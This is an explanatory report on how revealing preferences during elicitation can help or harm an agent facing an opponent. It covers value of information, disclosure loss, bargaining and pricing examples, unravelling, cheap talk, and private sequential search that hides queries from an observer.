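# Strategic disclosure in preference elicitation: how revealing one's preferences can harm an agent that faces an opponent

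## How preferences are elicited, and who can see the answers

Preference elicitation means learning what someone wants by asking questions. A travel agent does it when asking a customer whether a cheaper fare would make up for a longer journey. A program that negotiates energy contracts for a household must also learn the household's preferences before it can tell a good offer from a bad one. Elicitation is part of decision theory, the study of how to choose well under uncertainty, but it also involves game theory when someone with different interests is present. The knowledge that helps an agent choose well can then cost it money, because a seller who learns how badly a buyer wants the goods can raise the price.

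An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. An opponent is another player whose interests conflict at least partly with the agent's. An observer sees questions or actions but takes no part in the exchange. A query is one question put to a person, a database or an opponent.

A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the person likes better. Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making*, use the example of two commuters with the same start and destination. A taxi costs 20 and takes 10 units of time, the train costs 5 and takes 30, and two people who both choose the taxi split the fare. Which option is better for a commuter also depends on how much money their time is worth, which their utility function specifies.

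Game theorists call a player's private information its type. In this report, the type is mainly the player's preferences. In *Incentive Compatible Active Learning* (2019), for example, it is a parameter of the player's utility function, and an analyst tries to find it by offering the player pairs of outcomes, one pair at a time. In a simple sale, the type may be a single number, the reservation price, which is the most a buyer will pay or the least a seller will accept.

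In a zero-sum game one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, as when two people divide a fixed sum. In a mixed-motive game the players have some interests in common and some opposed. Most bargaining is mixed-motive, since buyer and seller both want a deal but disagree about the price.

### Choosing which question to ask

Elicitation is active when each question depends on the earlier answers. The usual procedure is a loop:

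1. Hold a belief about the user's utility, in the form of probabilities over the utility functions the user might have.
2. For each available question, work out how good the best decision would be after each possible answer, and average over the answers. Subtract the value of the best decision available now. The difference is the question's value of information.
3. Subtract the cost of asking, and ask the question with the largest remainder.
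4. Update the belief and go back to step 2. When no question is worth its cost, stop asking and act.

Some methods keep the same elicitation loop but choose questions by a different criterion. For example, minimax-regret questioning picks the question that minimizes the worst possible loss from a wrong guess.

Baarslag and Kaisers (2017), in *The Value of Information in Automated Negotiation*, worked the procedure out for an agent that bargains on behalf of a user it only partly understands. The opponent accepts each possible offer with some probability. The agent can make a limited number of offers before a deadline, and failing to agree is worth zero. Its plan $\pi$ is a sequence of offers. To value a plan under the belief $p$, the agent takes each offer in it, multiplies the chance that the negotiation ends there by the utility it expects the user to get, and adds up the results. Call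 the total $EU(\pi, p)$. The value of a query $q$ with possible answers $r$ is then

$$VOI(q,p) = \mathbb{E}_r\left[\max_\pi EU(\pi, p \mid r)\right] - \max_\pi EU(\pi, p)$$

and the agent asks the query with the largest $VOI(q,p) - c(q)$, where $c(q)$ is the cost of asking, provided the result is positive.

This calculation requires the best sequence of offers for every answer to every question. Baarslag and Kaisers proved that a greedy method finds that sequence. The method adds offers one at a time, always choosing the one that improves the plan most, and sends them in descending order of expected utility to the user. The computation then grows only in proportion to the number of queries times the number of outcomes.

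Their running example is Alice, whose energy agent can propose two deals to a neighbour. Deal $x$ has a known utility $u_x$, which is below 3/4. Deal $y$ could be worth anything from 1/2 to 1 to her, with all values equally likely, so it is worth 3/4 on average. The agent plans to offer $y$ first and fall back on $x$. It can ask Alice one question, whether $y$ is worth more than 3/4. A yes raises the expected value of $y$ to 7/8, so the plan doesn't change. A no lowers it to 5/8. If $u_x$ is below 5/8, the plan doesn't change after a no either, so the question has no value.

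If $u_x$ lies between 5/8 and 3/4, a no makes the agent offer $x$ first. The switch gains $u_x - 5/8$, but only in the case where the neighbour would have accepted either deal; otherwise the order of the offers makes no difference. Since a no has probability 1/2, the value of the question is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(u_x - \tfrac{5}{8}\right)\alpha_x\alpha_y$$

where $\alpha_x$ and $\alpha_y$ are the neighbour's chances of accepting each deal. With $u_x = 0.7$ and acceptance chances of 0.8 and 0.5, that comes to 0.015 on a scale where 1 is the best possible deal. Even in the most favourable case it is only 1/16. The question halves the range of what $y$ might be worth, and the agent should still skip it unless asking is very cheap.

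The experiments also show that a more accurate picture of the user does not necessarily lead to better decisions. Baarslag and Kaisers used Genius, a simulation platform for automated negotiation, with three scenarios that ranged from a laptop sale with many win-win outcomes to a pure division of spoils. The agent could choose from 258 queries, each of the form "is this outcome worth more than $c$?". One comparison agent always asked the query that came closest to splitting its belief in half, a sensible way to build an accurate picture of the user. The value-of-information agent beat it at every query cost. It also did significantly better than an agent that asked nothing when a query cost less than 6% of the maximum attainable utility.

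The set-up simplifies the agent's problem in several ways. The agent looks only one question ahead, because planning a whole series optimally is intractable in general. The simulated user always answers truthfully. Most important here, the opponent makes no offers and accepts with fixed probabilities, so nothing it learns about the user can change what it does. The cost $c(q)$ includes only the bother to the user.

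### Adding the cost of being known

Suppose an agent must choose between two contracts, each equally likely to be the right one for its principal. The right contract is worth 10 and the wrong one 4, so guessing yields 7 on average. Asking the principal costs 1 and guarantees the right contract, which leaves 9. The value of information is 3 and the cost is 1, so the agent should ask.

If a supplier learns the answer before anyone signs and charges 4 more for the contract the principal needs, asking yields 10 − 1 − 4 = 5. That is 2 less than a blind guess yields, even though the answer is as accurate as before.

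The 4 in this example is a disclosure loss: what an agent loses because an opponent learns its preferences. With it, the stopping rule becomes:

**Ask only if the value of information exceeds the query cost plus the disclosure loss.**

Let $V_0$ be the expected payoff from deciding without asking. Let $V_1$ be the expected payoff from asking when nobody else learns anything, and $W$ the expected payoff from asking when the opponent learns something and responds to it, both before subtracting the query cost $c$. The value of information is $V_1 - V_0$ and the disclosure loss is $V_1 - W$. Asking is worthwhile when $W - c > V_0$, or equivalently, when the value of information exceeds the disclosure loss plus the query cost. This rule follows from the definitions and is not a published theorem. The hard part is estimating $W$, which depends on what the opponent can infer and how it will respond.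 In the contract example, if the supplier learns the answer only with probability $s$, the expected disclosure loss is $4s$, and asking is worthwhile as long as $s$ is below one half.

Baarslag and Kaisers allow any cost for any query, so their formula can account for the disclosure loss through $c(q)$ alone if each question carries a fixed expected loss. Often a fixed term will not be enough, because the loss can depend on which answer comes back, how the agent uses it, and what the opponent already knew.

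Disclosure loss can also be negative, which means the agent gains when others know its preferences. Suppose Ann, one of the two commuters, weighs cost and time equally. Her burden is 15 for a taxi alone, 10 for a shared taxi and 17.5 for the train, so she takes the taxi whatever the other commuter, Ben, does. Ben puts a weight of 0.7 on cost and 0.3 on time, so his burden is 17 for a taxi alone, 10 for a shared taxi and 12.5 for the train. If he thinks Ann is as likely to take the train as the taxi, he takes the train, and Ann pays the full fare. If he knows her preferences, he shares her taxi, and her burden falls from 15 to 10. Her disclosure loss is therefore −5. An agent that would have booked Ann's taxi anyway learns nothing useful by asking for her preferences, but it should still ask where Ben can hear the answer if asking adds less than 5 to her burden.

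*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) describes a game with the same structure, in which two researchers choose what to work on. One strictly prefers a particular problem, and her colleague mainly wants to work on the same problem as her. If the colleague does not know her preference, they may choose different problems, which leaves both worse off.

### Questions, answers and actions

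An opponent can learn an agent's preferences from the questions that an observer sees, from the answers the agent gives to the opponent, or from actions that depend on what the agent has learned. These channels are worth distinguishing because closing one does not close the others.

In active elicitation, each question depends on the answers so far, so the questions themselves reveal something about those answers. If an agent asks whether a deal is worth more than 0.5 and then whether it is worth more than 0.7, the first answer was very probably yes. *Vote Elicitation* points out that in elections, what a protocol should ask one voter depends on what other voters have already revealed. A voter who knows this can learn about the others from the question alone. The same paper shows that elicitation creates additional opportunities to manipulate the result.

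When the opponent asks the questions or listens in, the answers give it information, and the respondent can choose what to say with that in mind. *Incentive Compatible Active Learning* therefore treats a respondent's choices as the product of a strategy, and its protocol carries out the response to the last question so that an answer has consequences for the respondent. Self-interested players sometimes choose to communicate anyway. In *Preference Communication in Multi-Objective Normal-Form Games*, Röpke, Roijers and colleagues (2021) studied pairs of learning agents that did not know each other's utility functions. The agents took turns announcing a preference over their own actions and responding to the announcement. When they also had to learn whether to communicate at all, communication emerged among both self-interested and cooperative agents.

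An agent's actions reveal information about its preferences even when it doesn't state them. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (2021) considers two people who each enter their preferences into a learning program, which then plays a game of opposed interests for them. Neither program directly receives the other person's utilities, but those utilities still affect its behaviour through the moves it responds to. Opponent modelling deliberately uses this link to estimate another player's preferences or strategy from their behaviour. For example, the negotiator in *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (2026) updates its estimate of each opponent's priorities every round.

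An agent that questions its own principal in private has dealt with the first two channels but is still exposed to the last. A question has value only if some answer would change what the agent does, and an action that changes with the answer is evidence about the answer. In Alice's example with $u_x = 0.7$, her agent opens with $y$ after a yes and with $x$ after a no, so a neighbour who understands the agent's method can infer her private reply from the first offer. The greedy plan makes offers in descending order of their expected value to the user, so an opponent who keeps refusing learns more and more of the user's ranking.

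An action that reveals an agent's preferences can harm the agent only if the opponent knows roughly how the agent chooses and still has something to decide after seeing the action. A neighbour who can only accept or refuse Alice's offer, and who will never deal with her again, may have no use for her ranking.

### How multi-agent researchers posed the problem

In their survey of agents that pursue several goals at once alongside other agents, Rădulescu and colleagues observed that when a team shares one utility function, a program can estimate it by querying the user it belongs to. When there are several users with conflicting interests, those who benefit from hiding their preferences might lie. The survey left open whether a mechanism, meaning a set of rules and payments that makes honesty the best policy, can get users to reveal their preferences truthfully, and if not, whether their utility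 functions can be estimated from behaviour alone. Rădulescu and colleagues also noted that some users may be unable to put their utility function into words, a problem that incentives for honesty don't solve.

In their work on cooperation, Dafoe and colleagues noted that people may not be fully conscious of their own preferences, which makes elicitation hard even when everyone's interests agree. They added that conflicting incentives give people a motive to misrepresent their preferences. Under pure conflict, they saw no reason to communicate at all, because a message that helps the sender can only harm a listener who acts on it.

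In *MOMALAND*, Felten, Ucak and colleagues (2024) introduced a collection of test environments for learning agents with several objectives. They wrote that sharing preferences openly helps both sides when there is a single user and agent, or a team with one utility function. When each user has a separate utility function, an agent may model its opponents' utilities to gain an advantage, and users may do better to actively hide theirs. As far as they knew, nobody had yet studied agents that learn their own user's preferences while also learning how to act among others. They suggested negotiation and social contracts as possible starting points.

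Rădulescu (2024), in the overview *The World is a Multi-Objective Multi-Agent System*, still counted the case where agents have individual rewards and unknown utility functions among the open challenges. Xia and Herrmann (2026), in *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this case by assuming that all agents share one team reward and that the team's preference is given from outside, so no agent has a reason to hide anything from another.

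## When an opponent's knowledge of one's preferences hurts, and when it helps

An agent never gains by revealing its preferences to an opponent in a zero-sum game. In a mixed-motive game, it may gain or lose, depending on how the opponent can use the knowledge.

### Zero-sum games

Suppose chance picks the agent's type, and only the agent learns which type it is. The agent chooses a strategy $\sigma$, which may prescribe different actions for different types. The opponent chooses a strategy $\tau$ from the set $T$ of strategies open to it. Write $g(\sigma,\tau)$ for the agent's expected payoff. The opponent gains whatever the agent loses, so it picks the $\tau$ that makes $g$ smallest, and the most the agent can guarantee itself is

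$$V(T) = \max_\sigma \min_{\tau \in T} g(\sigma,\tau)$$

An opponent that doesn't know the agent's type has to act the same way against every type. Let $T_0$ be the set of strategies that do this, including random ones. An opponent that knows the type can also act differently against different types, so it chooses from a larger set, $T_1$. Everything in $T_0$ is also in $T_1$, because an informed opponent can always ignore what it knows. Whatever $\sigma$ the agent picks, the minimum over the larger set is no higher than the minimum over the smaller one:

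$$\min_{\tau \in T_1} g(\sigma,\tau) \le \min_{\tau \in T_0} g(\sigma,\tau)$$

Since this is true for every $\sigma$, it is still true after the agent chooses the best one. So $V(T_1) \le V(T_0)$, and the disclosure loss, $V(T_0) - V(T_1)$, is never negative. The same argument applies if the opponent gets only a hint about the type, since the opponent can ignore a hint too.

For example, suppose a principal is equally likely to want either of two items. The agent requests one item while the opponent simultaneously blocks one. The agent scores 1 if it gets the item the principal wants and 0 otherwise, and the opponent scores the negative of that. If the opponent doesn't know which item the principal wants, it blocks that item half the time, so the agent's expected score is 1/2. An opponent that does know always blocks it, which reduces the agent's score to 0.

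With two types the loss cannot be larger than that, relative to what is at stake. If there are $n$ possible types, an uninformed opponent can guess one at random and act as an informed opponent would if the guess were right. It is right with probability $1/n$. Where the guess is wrong, the agent gets at most its best possible payoff, $M$. So $V(T_0) \le \frac{1}{n}V(T_1) + (1-\frac{1}{n})M$, which gives

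$$V(T_0) - V(T_1) \le \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{n}\right)\left(M - V(T_1)\right)$$

In the blocking game $n = 2$, $M = 1$ and $V(T_1) = 0$, so the limit is 1/2, exactly what the agent loses.

*Value-Based Distance Between Information Structures* (Gensbittel, Pęski and Renault, 2021) measures how much a difference in who knows what could matter in any zero-sum game with payoffs between −1 and 1. When there are finitely many possible signals, this reduces to a convex optimisation problem, which standard methods can solve. In zero-sum games, a player does better when its own information improves or its opponent's gets worse, but the paper points out that this rule fails in other games.

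### Why the proof fails in mixed-motive games

The proof uses the conflict of interest at one point, where the opponent picks $\tau$ to minimise the agent's payoff. In a mixed-motive game, the opponent maximises its own payoff instead. Knowing the agent's preferences still gives the opponent more strategies to choose from, but the one it prefers may be good or bad for the agent. When Ben learned that Ann would take the taxi, he changed his plan to save himself money, which also saved her money.

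Being able to ignore information also no longer protects a player from being harmed by having it. *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, 2020) illustrates this with a card game from Bassan and colleagues. A card is red or black with equal probability. Player 1 guesses the colour aloud, and then player 2 guesses. If their guesses match, each gets $2. If they differ, the player who is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing.

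When neither player has seen the card, player 2 names the opposite colour and each expects $3. When both have seen it, both name the true colour and get $2 each. They would be better off if both ignored the card, but player 2 won't do that once player 1 has spoken. If player 1 named the true colour, player 2 gets $2 for naming it too and nothing for naming the other. If player 1 named the wrong colour, player 2 gets $6 for naming the true one and only $2 for repeating the wrong one. Player 1 can foresee this, so player 1 names the true colour.

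Mixed-motive games have no general rule like the one for zero-sum games, so finding the effect of disclosure requires analyzing the particular game.

### A sale

A buyer values a good at 10 or at 6, with equal probability. The seller has no costs and makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer, and a buyer who is indifferent accepts. (Repeated purchases are harder to analyse, because accepting one price can affect the next.)

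If the seller doesn't know the buyer's value, a price of 6 always sells and earns 6, while a price of 10 sells half the time and earns 5 on average. The seller therefore charges 6, so a buyer who values the good at 10 gains 4 and a buyer who values it at 6 gains nothing. If the seller knows the value, it charges the high-value buyer 10 and the low-value buyer 6. The high-value buyer loses 4 and the low-value buyer loses nothing, so the average disclosure loss is 2. The seller's average earnings rise from 6 to 8. The buyer gets the good in both cases, so the seller's knowledge only moves money from the buyer to the seller.

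The loss depends on what the seller would have done without the knowledge. Suppose the high value has probability 0.7. The uninformed seller now earns more by charging 10, which brings in 7 on average, and low-value buyers go without. A seller that learns each buyer's value also sells to low-value buyers, at a price of 6. Buyers are no worse off, but they are no better off either, because this seller always takes the whole gain from each sale.

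It also matters whether the seller knows that the buyer is informed. In this example the probabilities are again equal, and the buyer is an agent that has to ask its principal what the good is worth. An agent that hasn't asked will pay up to the average, 8, and a seller who knows this charges 8, which leaves the agent no gain. If the agent asks in secret, the seller still charges 8, and the agent buys only when the good is worth 10, for an average gain of 1. If the seller knows that the agent has asked but doesn't know the answer, it lowers the price to 6, and the agent's average gain is 2. If the seller also learns the answer, the agent's gain falls back to 0. So the agent should prove to the seller that it has asked, if it can, and keep the answer private.

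### A trade over two issues

Now suppose two sides, A and B, are dividing two issues, each of which they can split in any proportion. All of issue 1 is worth 8 to A and 2 to B. All of issue 2 is worth 2 to A and 8 to B. Either side can insist on splitting both issues evenly, so neither accepts less than the 5 it would get that way.

| Who knows the other side's priorities | A gets | B gets | Total |
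|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Only A | 8.75 | 5 | 13.75 |
| Both | 8 | 8 | 16 |

When both agents know each other's preferences, and neither lies about its priorities, each can take all of the issue it cares about more. When only A knows the other's preferences, it can look for the offer that gives up the least while still giving B the value of 5 that B insists on. Issue 2 is worth 8 to B, so A offers 5/8 of it. A keeps all of issue 1, worth 8 to A, and 3/8 of issue 2, worth 0.75 to A.

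B is no worse off when A alone knows than when neither does. But B would get 3 more if both knew, and A gains only 0.75 by withholding that 3. When both know, the even result of 8 each is a natural compromise, though the rules don't force it. A could still demand 8.75, but B could make the mirror-image demand, and neither has a better claim.

Here the opponent's knowledge raises the total from 10 to as much as 16, which it could not do in the sale. Whether the side that disclosed gets any of the increase depends on what it knows about the opponent and how good its fallback is.

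### When silence counts as evidence

So far, whether the opponent knows the agent's preferences has been fixed. Often the agent can choose whether to reveal them, and the opponent can then also draw conclusions from a refusal. The classic analyses of this are Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981).

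Suppose a product's quality is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4, and buyers pay what they expect the quality to be. Sellers can prove their quality at no cost or stay silent, but they cannot lie. If every seller stayed silent, buyers would pay 2.5, so sellers with quality 3 or 4 would rather prove it. Buyers would then infer that a silent seller has quality 1 or 2 and pay 1.5, so the seller with quality 2 would also prove it. Through this process, which economists call unravelling, every seller except the worst discloses, and buyers infer the worst seller's quality from its silence.

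Milgrom proved this for a salesman who holds several pieces of data $x$ about a product of unknown quality $\theta$. The salesman makes a report $r(x)$, which can be as vague as he likes but never false. He wants the buyer to buy as much as possible, and the buyer buys more the higher the quality she expects. Since he could always disclose everything, a report he chooses in equilibrium must do at least as well as that:

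$$\mathbb{E}[\theta \mid x] \le \mathbb{E}[\theta \mid r(x)] \quad \text{for every } x$$

Averaged over all possible data, both sides equal the expected quality before anyone has seen the data. If the right side were larger for some data, it would have to be smaller for others, which the inequality rules out. The two sides are therefore equal for all data, and the report omits nothing that matters to the buyer.

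This argument assumes that the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back and can take in everything he discloses. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can absorb only $k$ of the salesman's $N$ facts. In one equilibrium, he reports the $k$ most favourable facts, and she assumes the others are no better than the worst he reported. Later work added further exceptions for cases where disclosure is costly, the listener is naive, or the listener does not know whether the speaker has any evidence to show.

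A buyer who proves to a seller that their value for the good is low can get a lower price. If unravelling applied directly to buyers, they would prove their values one after another, starting with the lowest, until the seller knew them all, and a right to stay silent would protect none of them.

### Proving a range instead of a number

In the main example of *Voluntary Disclosure and Personalized Pricing* (Ali, Lewis and Vasserman, 2019), a seller with no costs faces a buyer whose value $v$ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the buyer discloses nothing, a price $p$ sells with probability $1-p$. The seller maximises expected revenue, $p(1-p)$, by charging 1/2, and earns 1/4 on average. The buyer gains 1/8 on average and doesn't buy if $v$ is below 1/2.

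Suppose first that the buyer must either prove the exact value or say nothing, much as a website may offer a choice between full tracking and none. In one equilibrium, called full unravelling, the seller treats silence as a sign that the value is 1, so every buyer discloses and the seller takes the entire surplus. In another equilibrium, every buyer stays silent and either pays 1/2 or doesn't buy.

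No equilibrium makes any buyer better off than that. A buyer who proves a value of $v$ pays $v$ and gains nothing, so every buyer with a value above the price charged to silent buyers stays silent. If that price were below 1/2, the seller could earn more by raising it to 1/2, because all the buyers who would pay 1/2 are silent.

The outcome changes when the buyer can prove that their value lies in some range. In the equilibrium that Ali and colleagues constructed, buyers with values above 1/2 prove only that their value is between 1/2 and 1. Buyers with values between 1/4 and 1/2 prove only that range, and so on down, with each range half as wide as the last. The seller charges the lowest value in each range because that price maximizes revenue. If buyers' values are spread evenly from $a$ to $2a$, a price $p$ in that range sells to a fraction $(2a-p)/a$ of them, and the revenue $p(2a-p)/a$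 is highest at $p = a$.

Half of all buyers therefore pay 1/2, a quarter pay 1/4, an eighth pay 1/8, and the average price is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4}\cdot\tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{8}\cdot\tfrac{1}{8} + \dots = \tfrac{1}{3}$$

Everyone buys, and the seller earns 1/3 on average instead of 1/4. Since the average value is 1/2, buyers gain the remaining 1/6 on average instead of 1/8. Buyers with values above 1/2 pay what they paid before, and almost everyone below 1/2 gains.

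This grouping does not unravel, because the seller charges 1/2 both to the whole group of buyers with values between 1/2 and 1 and to a buyer it knows has a value of exactly 1/2. The lowest-value buyer in the group therefore gets no discount for proving more about its value. In Milgrom's sales example, by contrast, any improvement in the buyer's opinion raises sales, so the seller with the best product in a group always gains by proving its quality.

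These halving ranges are also the best buyers can do on average when values are spread evenly. If the top range runs from $\lambda$ to 1, the seller charges $\lambda$ only if $\lambda$ is at least 1/2. Buyers below $\lambda$ face a copy of the original problem, shrunk by the factor $\lambda$. The lowest average price $P$ satisfies $P = \lambda(1-\lambda) + \lambda^2 P$, so $P = \lambda/(1+\lambda)$, which is smallest at the lowest value allowed, $\lambda = 1/2$.

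With other distributions of values, the arrangement that is best for buyers on average can leave some of them worse off. Ali and colleagues give an example with values of 1/3, 2/3 and 1, where grouping the top two values leads to an average price of about 1/2. If buyers with the highest value are instead separated and pay 1, buyers with the other two values pay 1/3, and the average price falls to 4/9.

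This requires a way to prove that a value lies in a range without revealing the value itself, perhaps through an intermediary that checks it. Buyers also have to settle on the same ranges. If the seller sees a range it did not expect, it assumes the buyer has the highest value in that range, so one buyer cannot start the system alone. The full unravelling equilibrium, in which buyers keep nothing, remains possible even with ranges.

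Competition makes it easier for a buyer to benefit from disclosure. In a model by Ali and colleagues, two sellers are at −1 and 1 on a line, and a buyer between them pays a travel cost equal to her distance from the seller she chooses. Without disclosure, both sellers charge 2. If the buyer can decide separately for each seller whether to prove her exact location or say nothing, a buyer at 0.8 reveals it to the far seller, who cuts the price to 0 to try to win her over. She tells the near seller nothing, so that seller infers only that she is between 0.5 and 1, and charges 1. She buys from the near seller, and her total cost, including travel, falls from 2.2 to 1.2.

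A buyer at 0.25 gains by telling both sellers her location. The far seller again charges 0, and the near seller can charge at most 0.5 without losing her, so her total cost falls from 2.75 to 1.25. Every buyer gains in this example because she can tell one seller and not the other, even though all-or-nothing disclosure was useless against a single seller.

### What people revealed to a bargaining agent

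People who can disclose their preferences without penalty do not always do so, and an agent can take advantage of those who do. In *A Study of Computational and Human Strategies in Revelation Games*, Peled, Gal and Kraus (2011) recruited 228 students to bargain over chips on a board of coloured squares. Each player had two equally likely goal squares, and only that player knew which was the real one. Moving onto a square required a chip of its colour. Every player lacked one or two of the chips needed to reach the goal, and the other player had them.

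Before bargaining, both players chose at the same time whether to reveal their goals, which they could not lie about. One of them, picked at random, then proposed an exchange of chips, and the other could accept or make a single counter-offer. A player scored 100 points for reaching the goal and 5 for each chip left over, and lost 10 for each square short of it. Revealing the goal made it easier for the other player to find a workable exchange, but a player who hid it could ask for more chips than necessary.

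On a board where one player lacked one chip and the other lacked two, the player lacking one revealed their goal 37% of the time and the player lacking two did so 46% of the time. On a board where both lacked one chip, the rate was 41%. Peled and colleagues suggest that people who needed two chips revealed more often to justify asking for them. These rates are far from full disclosure, but the game isn't a clean test of unravelling, because that argument applies to types that can be ranked from good news to bad, and goal squares have no obvious ranking of that kind.

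The software agent in the study, SIGAL, used earlier games to estimate how likely people were to accept each offer, and chose its offers accordingly. On the uneven board, the version that kept its own goal hidden asked for 125 points for itself when the person had revealed a goal and 115 when the person had not. It estimated that people who had revealed their goals were somewhat more likely to accept a given offer, and it had information about what they needed.

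The 10 points are a change in what the agent asked for, not a measured loss to the people who revealed their goals. The agent was also a better partner than most humans. Its first-round offers were worth an average of 120 points to the other side, compared with 96 for people's offers. Only 2% of its games ended without a deal, compared with 27% of games between people. The students received the same course credit regardless of their scores, so they may have been less careful about revealing their goals than people with money at stake.

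SIGAL's own disclosure made little difference. SIGAL calculated about the same value for revealing and hiding, so Peled and colleagues ran one version that always revealed and another that never did. The first averaged 114 points over 52 games and the second 118 over 58, but the difference was not statistically significant. Samples this small could easily have missed a small loss from disclosure.

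### Talk that nobody can check

Most statements about preferences come without proof. Game theorists call a message cheap talk if sending it doesn't directly lower the sender's payoff and binds nobody. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) contrasts cheap talk with signalling, where sending a message does lower the sender's payoff, and this loss makes the message credible.

In the sale, a buyer who says "it's only worth 6 to me" gives the seller no information, because buyers with a value of 10 would say the same if it lowered the price. Ann's announcement that she will take the taxi is just as easy to make, but Ben can believe it. If she were going to take the train whatever he did, his choice would not affect her fare, so she would gain nothing by misleading him.

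Crawford and Sobel's 1982 model covers the cases in between. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) describes a version in which a sender knows a number $x$ between 0 and 1, and a receiver who doesn't know it chooses an action $y$. The receiver's payoff is $-(y-x)^2$ and the sender's is $-(y-x-b)^2$, so the sender always wants an action higher by $b$ than the receiver does. The sender might be a department head who knows what budget the department needs and would like a bit more.

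If the receiver believed exact claims, the sender would inflate every one of them, but vague claims can be credible. Take $b = 0.1$, with every $x$ equally likely, and let the sender say only whether $x$ is below or above 0.3. The receiver responds with the middle of the stated range, 0.15 or 0.65. A sender with $x = 0.3$ wants 0.4, which is halfway between the two responses, so it is indifferent between them. Senders with $x$ below 0.3 prefer the low response and those with $x$ above 0.3 prefer the high one, so none has a reason to lie.

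Three messages would be too many here. For the sender to be indifferent at each boundary, each range must be wider than the one below it by $4b$, or 0.4. Three ranges would then take up more than 1.2 in total, and only 1 is available. An honest agent without proof can convey less as the conflict grows, and when $b$ reaches 1/4, even two ranges no longer fit. The only equilibrium left is babbling, in which messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them.

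These results assume players who reason their way to an equilibrium. Calvano and colleagues replaced the sender with a program that learns by trial and error which messages bring it the best outcomes. The receiver knows the program's current habits and responds as well as possible. They ran 1,000 simulations with no conflict of interest, 21 possible values of $x$, and messages that initially had no meaning. The program learned to deliver between 98% and 99.5% of the benefit of full information.

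When the program and the receiver have a conflict of interest, the program provably never settles on a stable way of communicating. In simulations, it lumped together all values above some threshold. Below the threshold, it kept exaggerating a little more, and the receiver kept correcting for it. Both sides still did better than in the best equilibrium of the original model. This result depends on the receiver keeping up with the exaggeration, and a slower receiver might not do as well.

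Röpke and colleagues studied settings in which both agents learn. In the self-interested version of their "preference communication", an agent announced its next action and then had to take it. Their preference communication was neither cheap talk nor a disclosure of utility functions. Both agents received the same two payoffs, $p_1$ and $p_2$, but valued their averages over many plays differently. Agent 1 used $p_1^2 + p_2^2$, which favours unequal payoffs, and agent 2 used $p_1 \cdot p_2$, which favours balanced ones.

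Two of the five games had no Nash equilibrium, meaning that for any pair of strategies, at least one agent could do better by changing its own. When the agents could choose whether to make announcements in these games, agent 1 ended up doing so about 80% of the time and agent 2 about 20%. Röpke and colleagues think this is most likely because agent 1 benefited early on from agent 2's mistakes in responding. Agent 2 could already get the balanced result it liked best without an announcement, so making one could only hurt it.

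In games with several equilibria, the agents sometimes used announcements to take turns. One of these games had an equilibrium worth 17 to agent 1 and 4 to agent 2, and another worth 13 and 6, so agent 1 preferred the first and agent 2 the second. In other runs the agents always announced or never did, depending on which had happened to work in the early rounds. A pair that always announced had therefore not necessarily found that announcing gave higher payoffs.

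## What a sequence of questions reveals to an observer

When each question depends on earlier answers, an observer can learn from the questions alone. For example, an online shop sees which suitcases a shopper looks at while working out the ideal size, but not whether each one seemed too big or too small.

Tsitsiklis, Xu and Xu (2018) model this kind of situation mathematically in *Private Sequential Learning*. A learner searches for a target number $x$ between 0 and 1. It chooses a query $q$, learns whether $x \ge q$, and then chooses the next query. An observer sees every query but none of the answers, and knows the learner's method except for the results of any coin flips it uses. The learner must find the target in as few queries as possible without letting the observer find it too.

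### Hiding one search among several

The fastest search is bisection, which always asks about the midpoint of the interval where the target must lie. If the target is 0.3, the queries are 0.5, 0.25, 0.375, 0.3125, 0.28125 and so on. Each answer halves the interval, so ten queries narrow it to a length of 1/1024.

The observer can infer every answer in this search except the tenth. The move from 0.5 down to 0.25 shows that the first answer was no, and the move up to 0.375 shows that the second was yes. The tenth query is at about 0.2998, and the observer knows that the target is within 1/1024 of it.

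The learner could instead ask 1,023 evenly spaced queries, fixed in advance. They would be the same for any target, so they would reveal nothing about it, but the learner would need about a hundred times as many.

Tsitsiklis and colleagues describe a compromise called replicated bisection. The learner runs the same search in several intervals at once, and only one of them holds the target. With four intervals and a target of 0.3, it works like this:

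1. Ask about 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The learner now knows that the target is between 0.25 and 0.5. The observer has learned nothing, because these queries are the same for every target.
2. Ask about the midpoints of all four intervals, from left to right: 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Only the answer about 0.375 is useful, and it is no.
3. Move to the lower half of every interval and ask about 0.0625, 0.3125, 0.5625 and 0.8125. Continue in this way, always copying the move that the real search requires.

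After eight rounds the learner has narrowed the target to an interval of length 1/1024. It has used 3 queries to find the right quarter and 32 for the parallel searches, 35 in all. The observer has seen four identical searches close in on points near 0.05, 0.3, 0.55 and 0.8, and can do no better than pick one at random.

Suppose the learner loses $c$ per query, plus $D$ if the observer guesses right. Replicated bisection cuts the expected disclosure loss from $D$ to $D/4$, so its 25 extra queries are worthwhile when $\tfrac{3}{4}D > 25c$, or when $D$ is more than about 33 times $c$.

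### How many queries privacy takes

The general problem has three parameters. The learner's estimate must always be within $\epsilon/2$ of the target, and in the example $\epsilon$ is 1/1024. The observer succeeds if its guess $\tilde{x}$ is within $\delta/2$ of the target, where $\delta$ is at least $2\epsilon$. The privacy level $L$ limits how often the observer may succeed. If the target is random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely, a method is private when every possible way of guessing from the queries satisfies

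$$P\left(|\tilde{x} - x| \le \tfrac{\delta}{2}\right) \le \tfrac{1}{L}$$

No method can achieve this if $\delta$ is larger than $1/L$, because an observer who ignored the queries and always guessed 1/2 would succeed too often.

Tsitsiklis and colleagues mainly studied a fixed target, with no probabilities attached. In this setting, a method is private if it always takes at least $L$ intervals of length $\delta$ to cover the set of all targets that could have led to the queries the observer saw. Equivalently, the observer has no way of guessing that succeeds with probability above $1/L$ for *every* target in the set.

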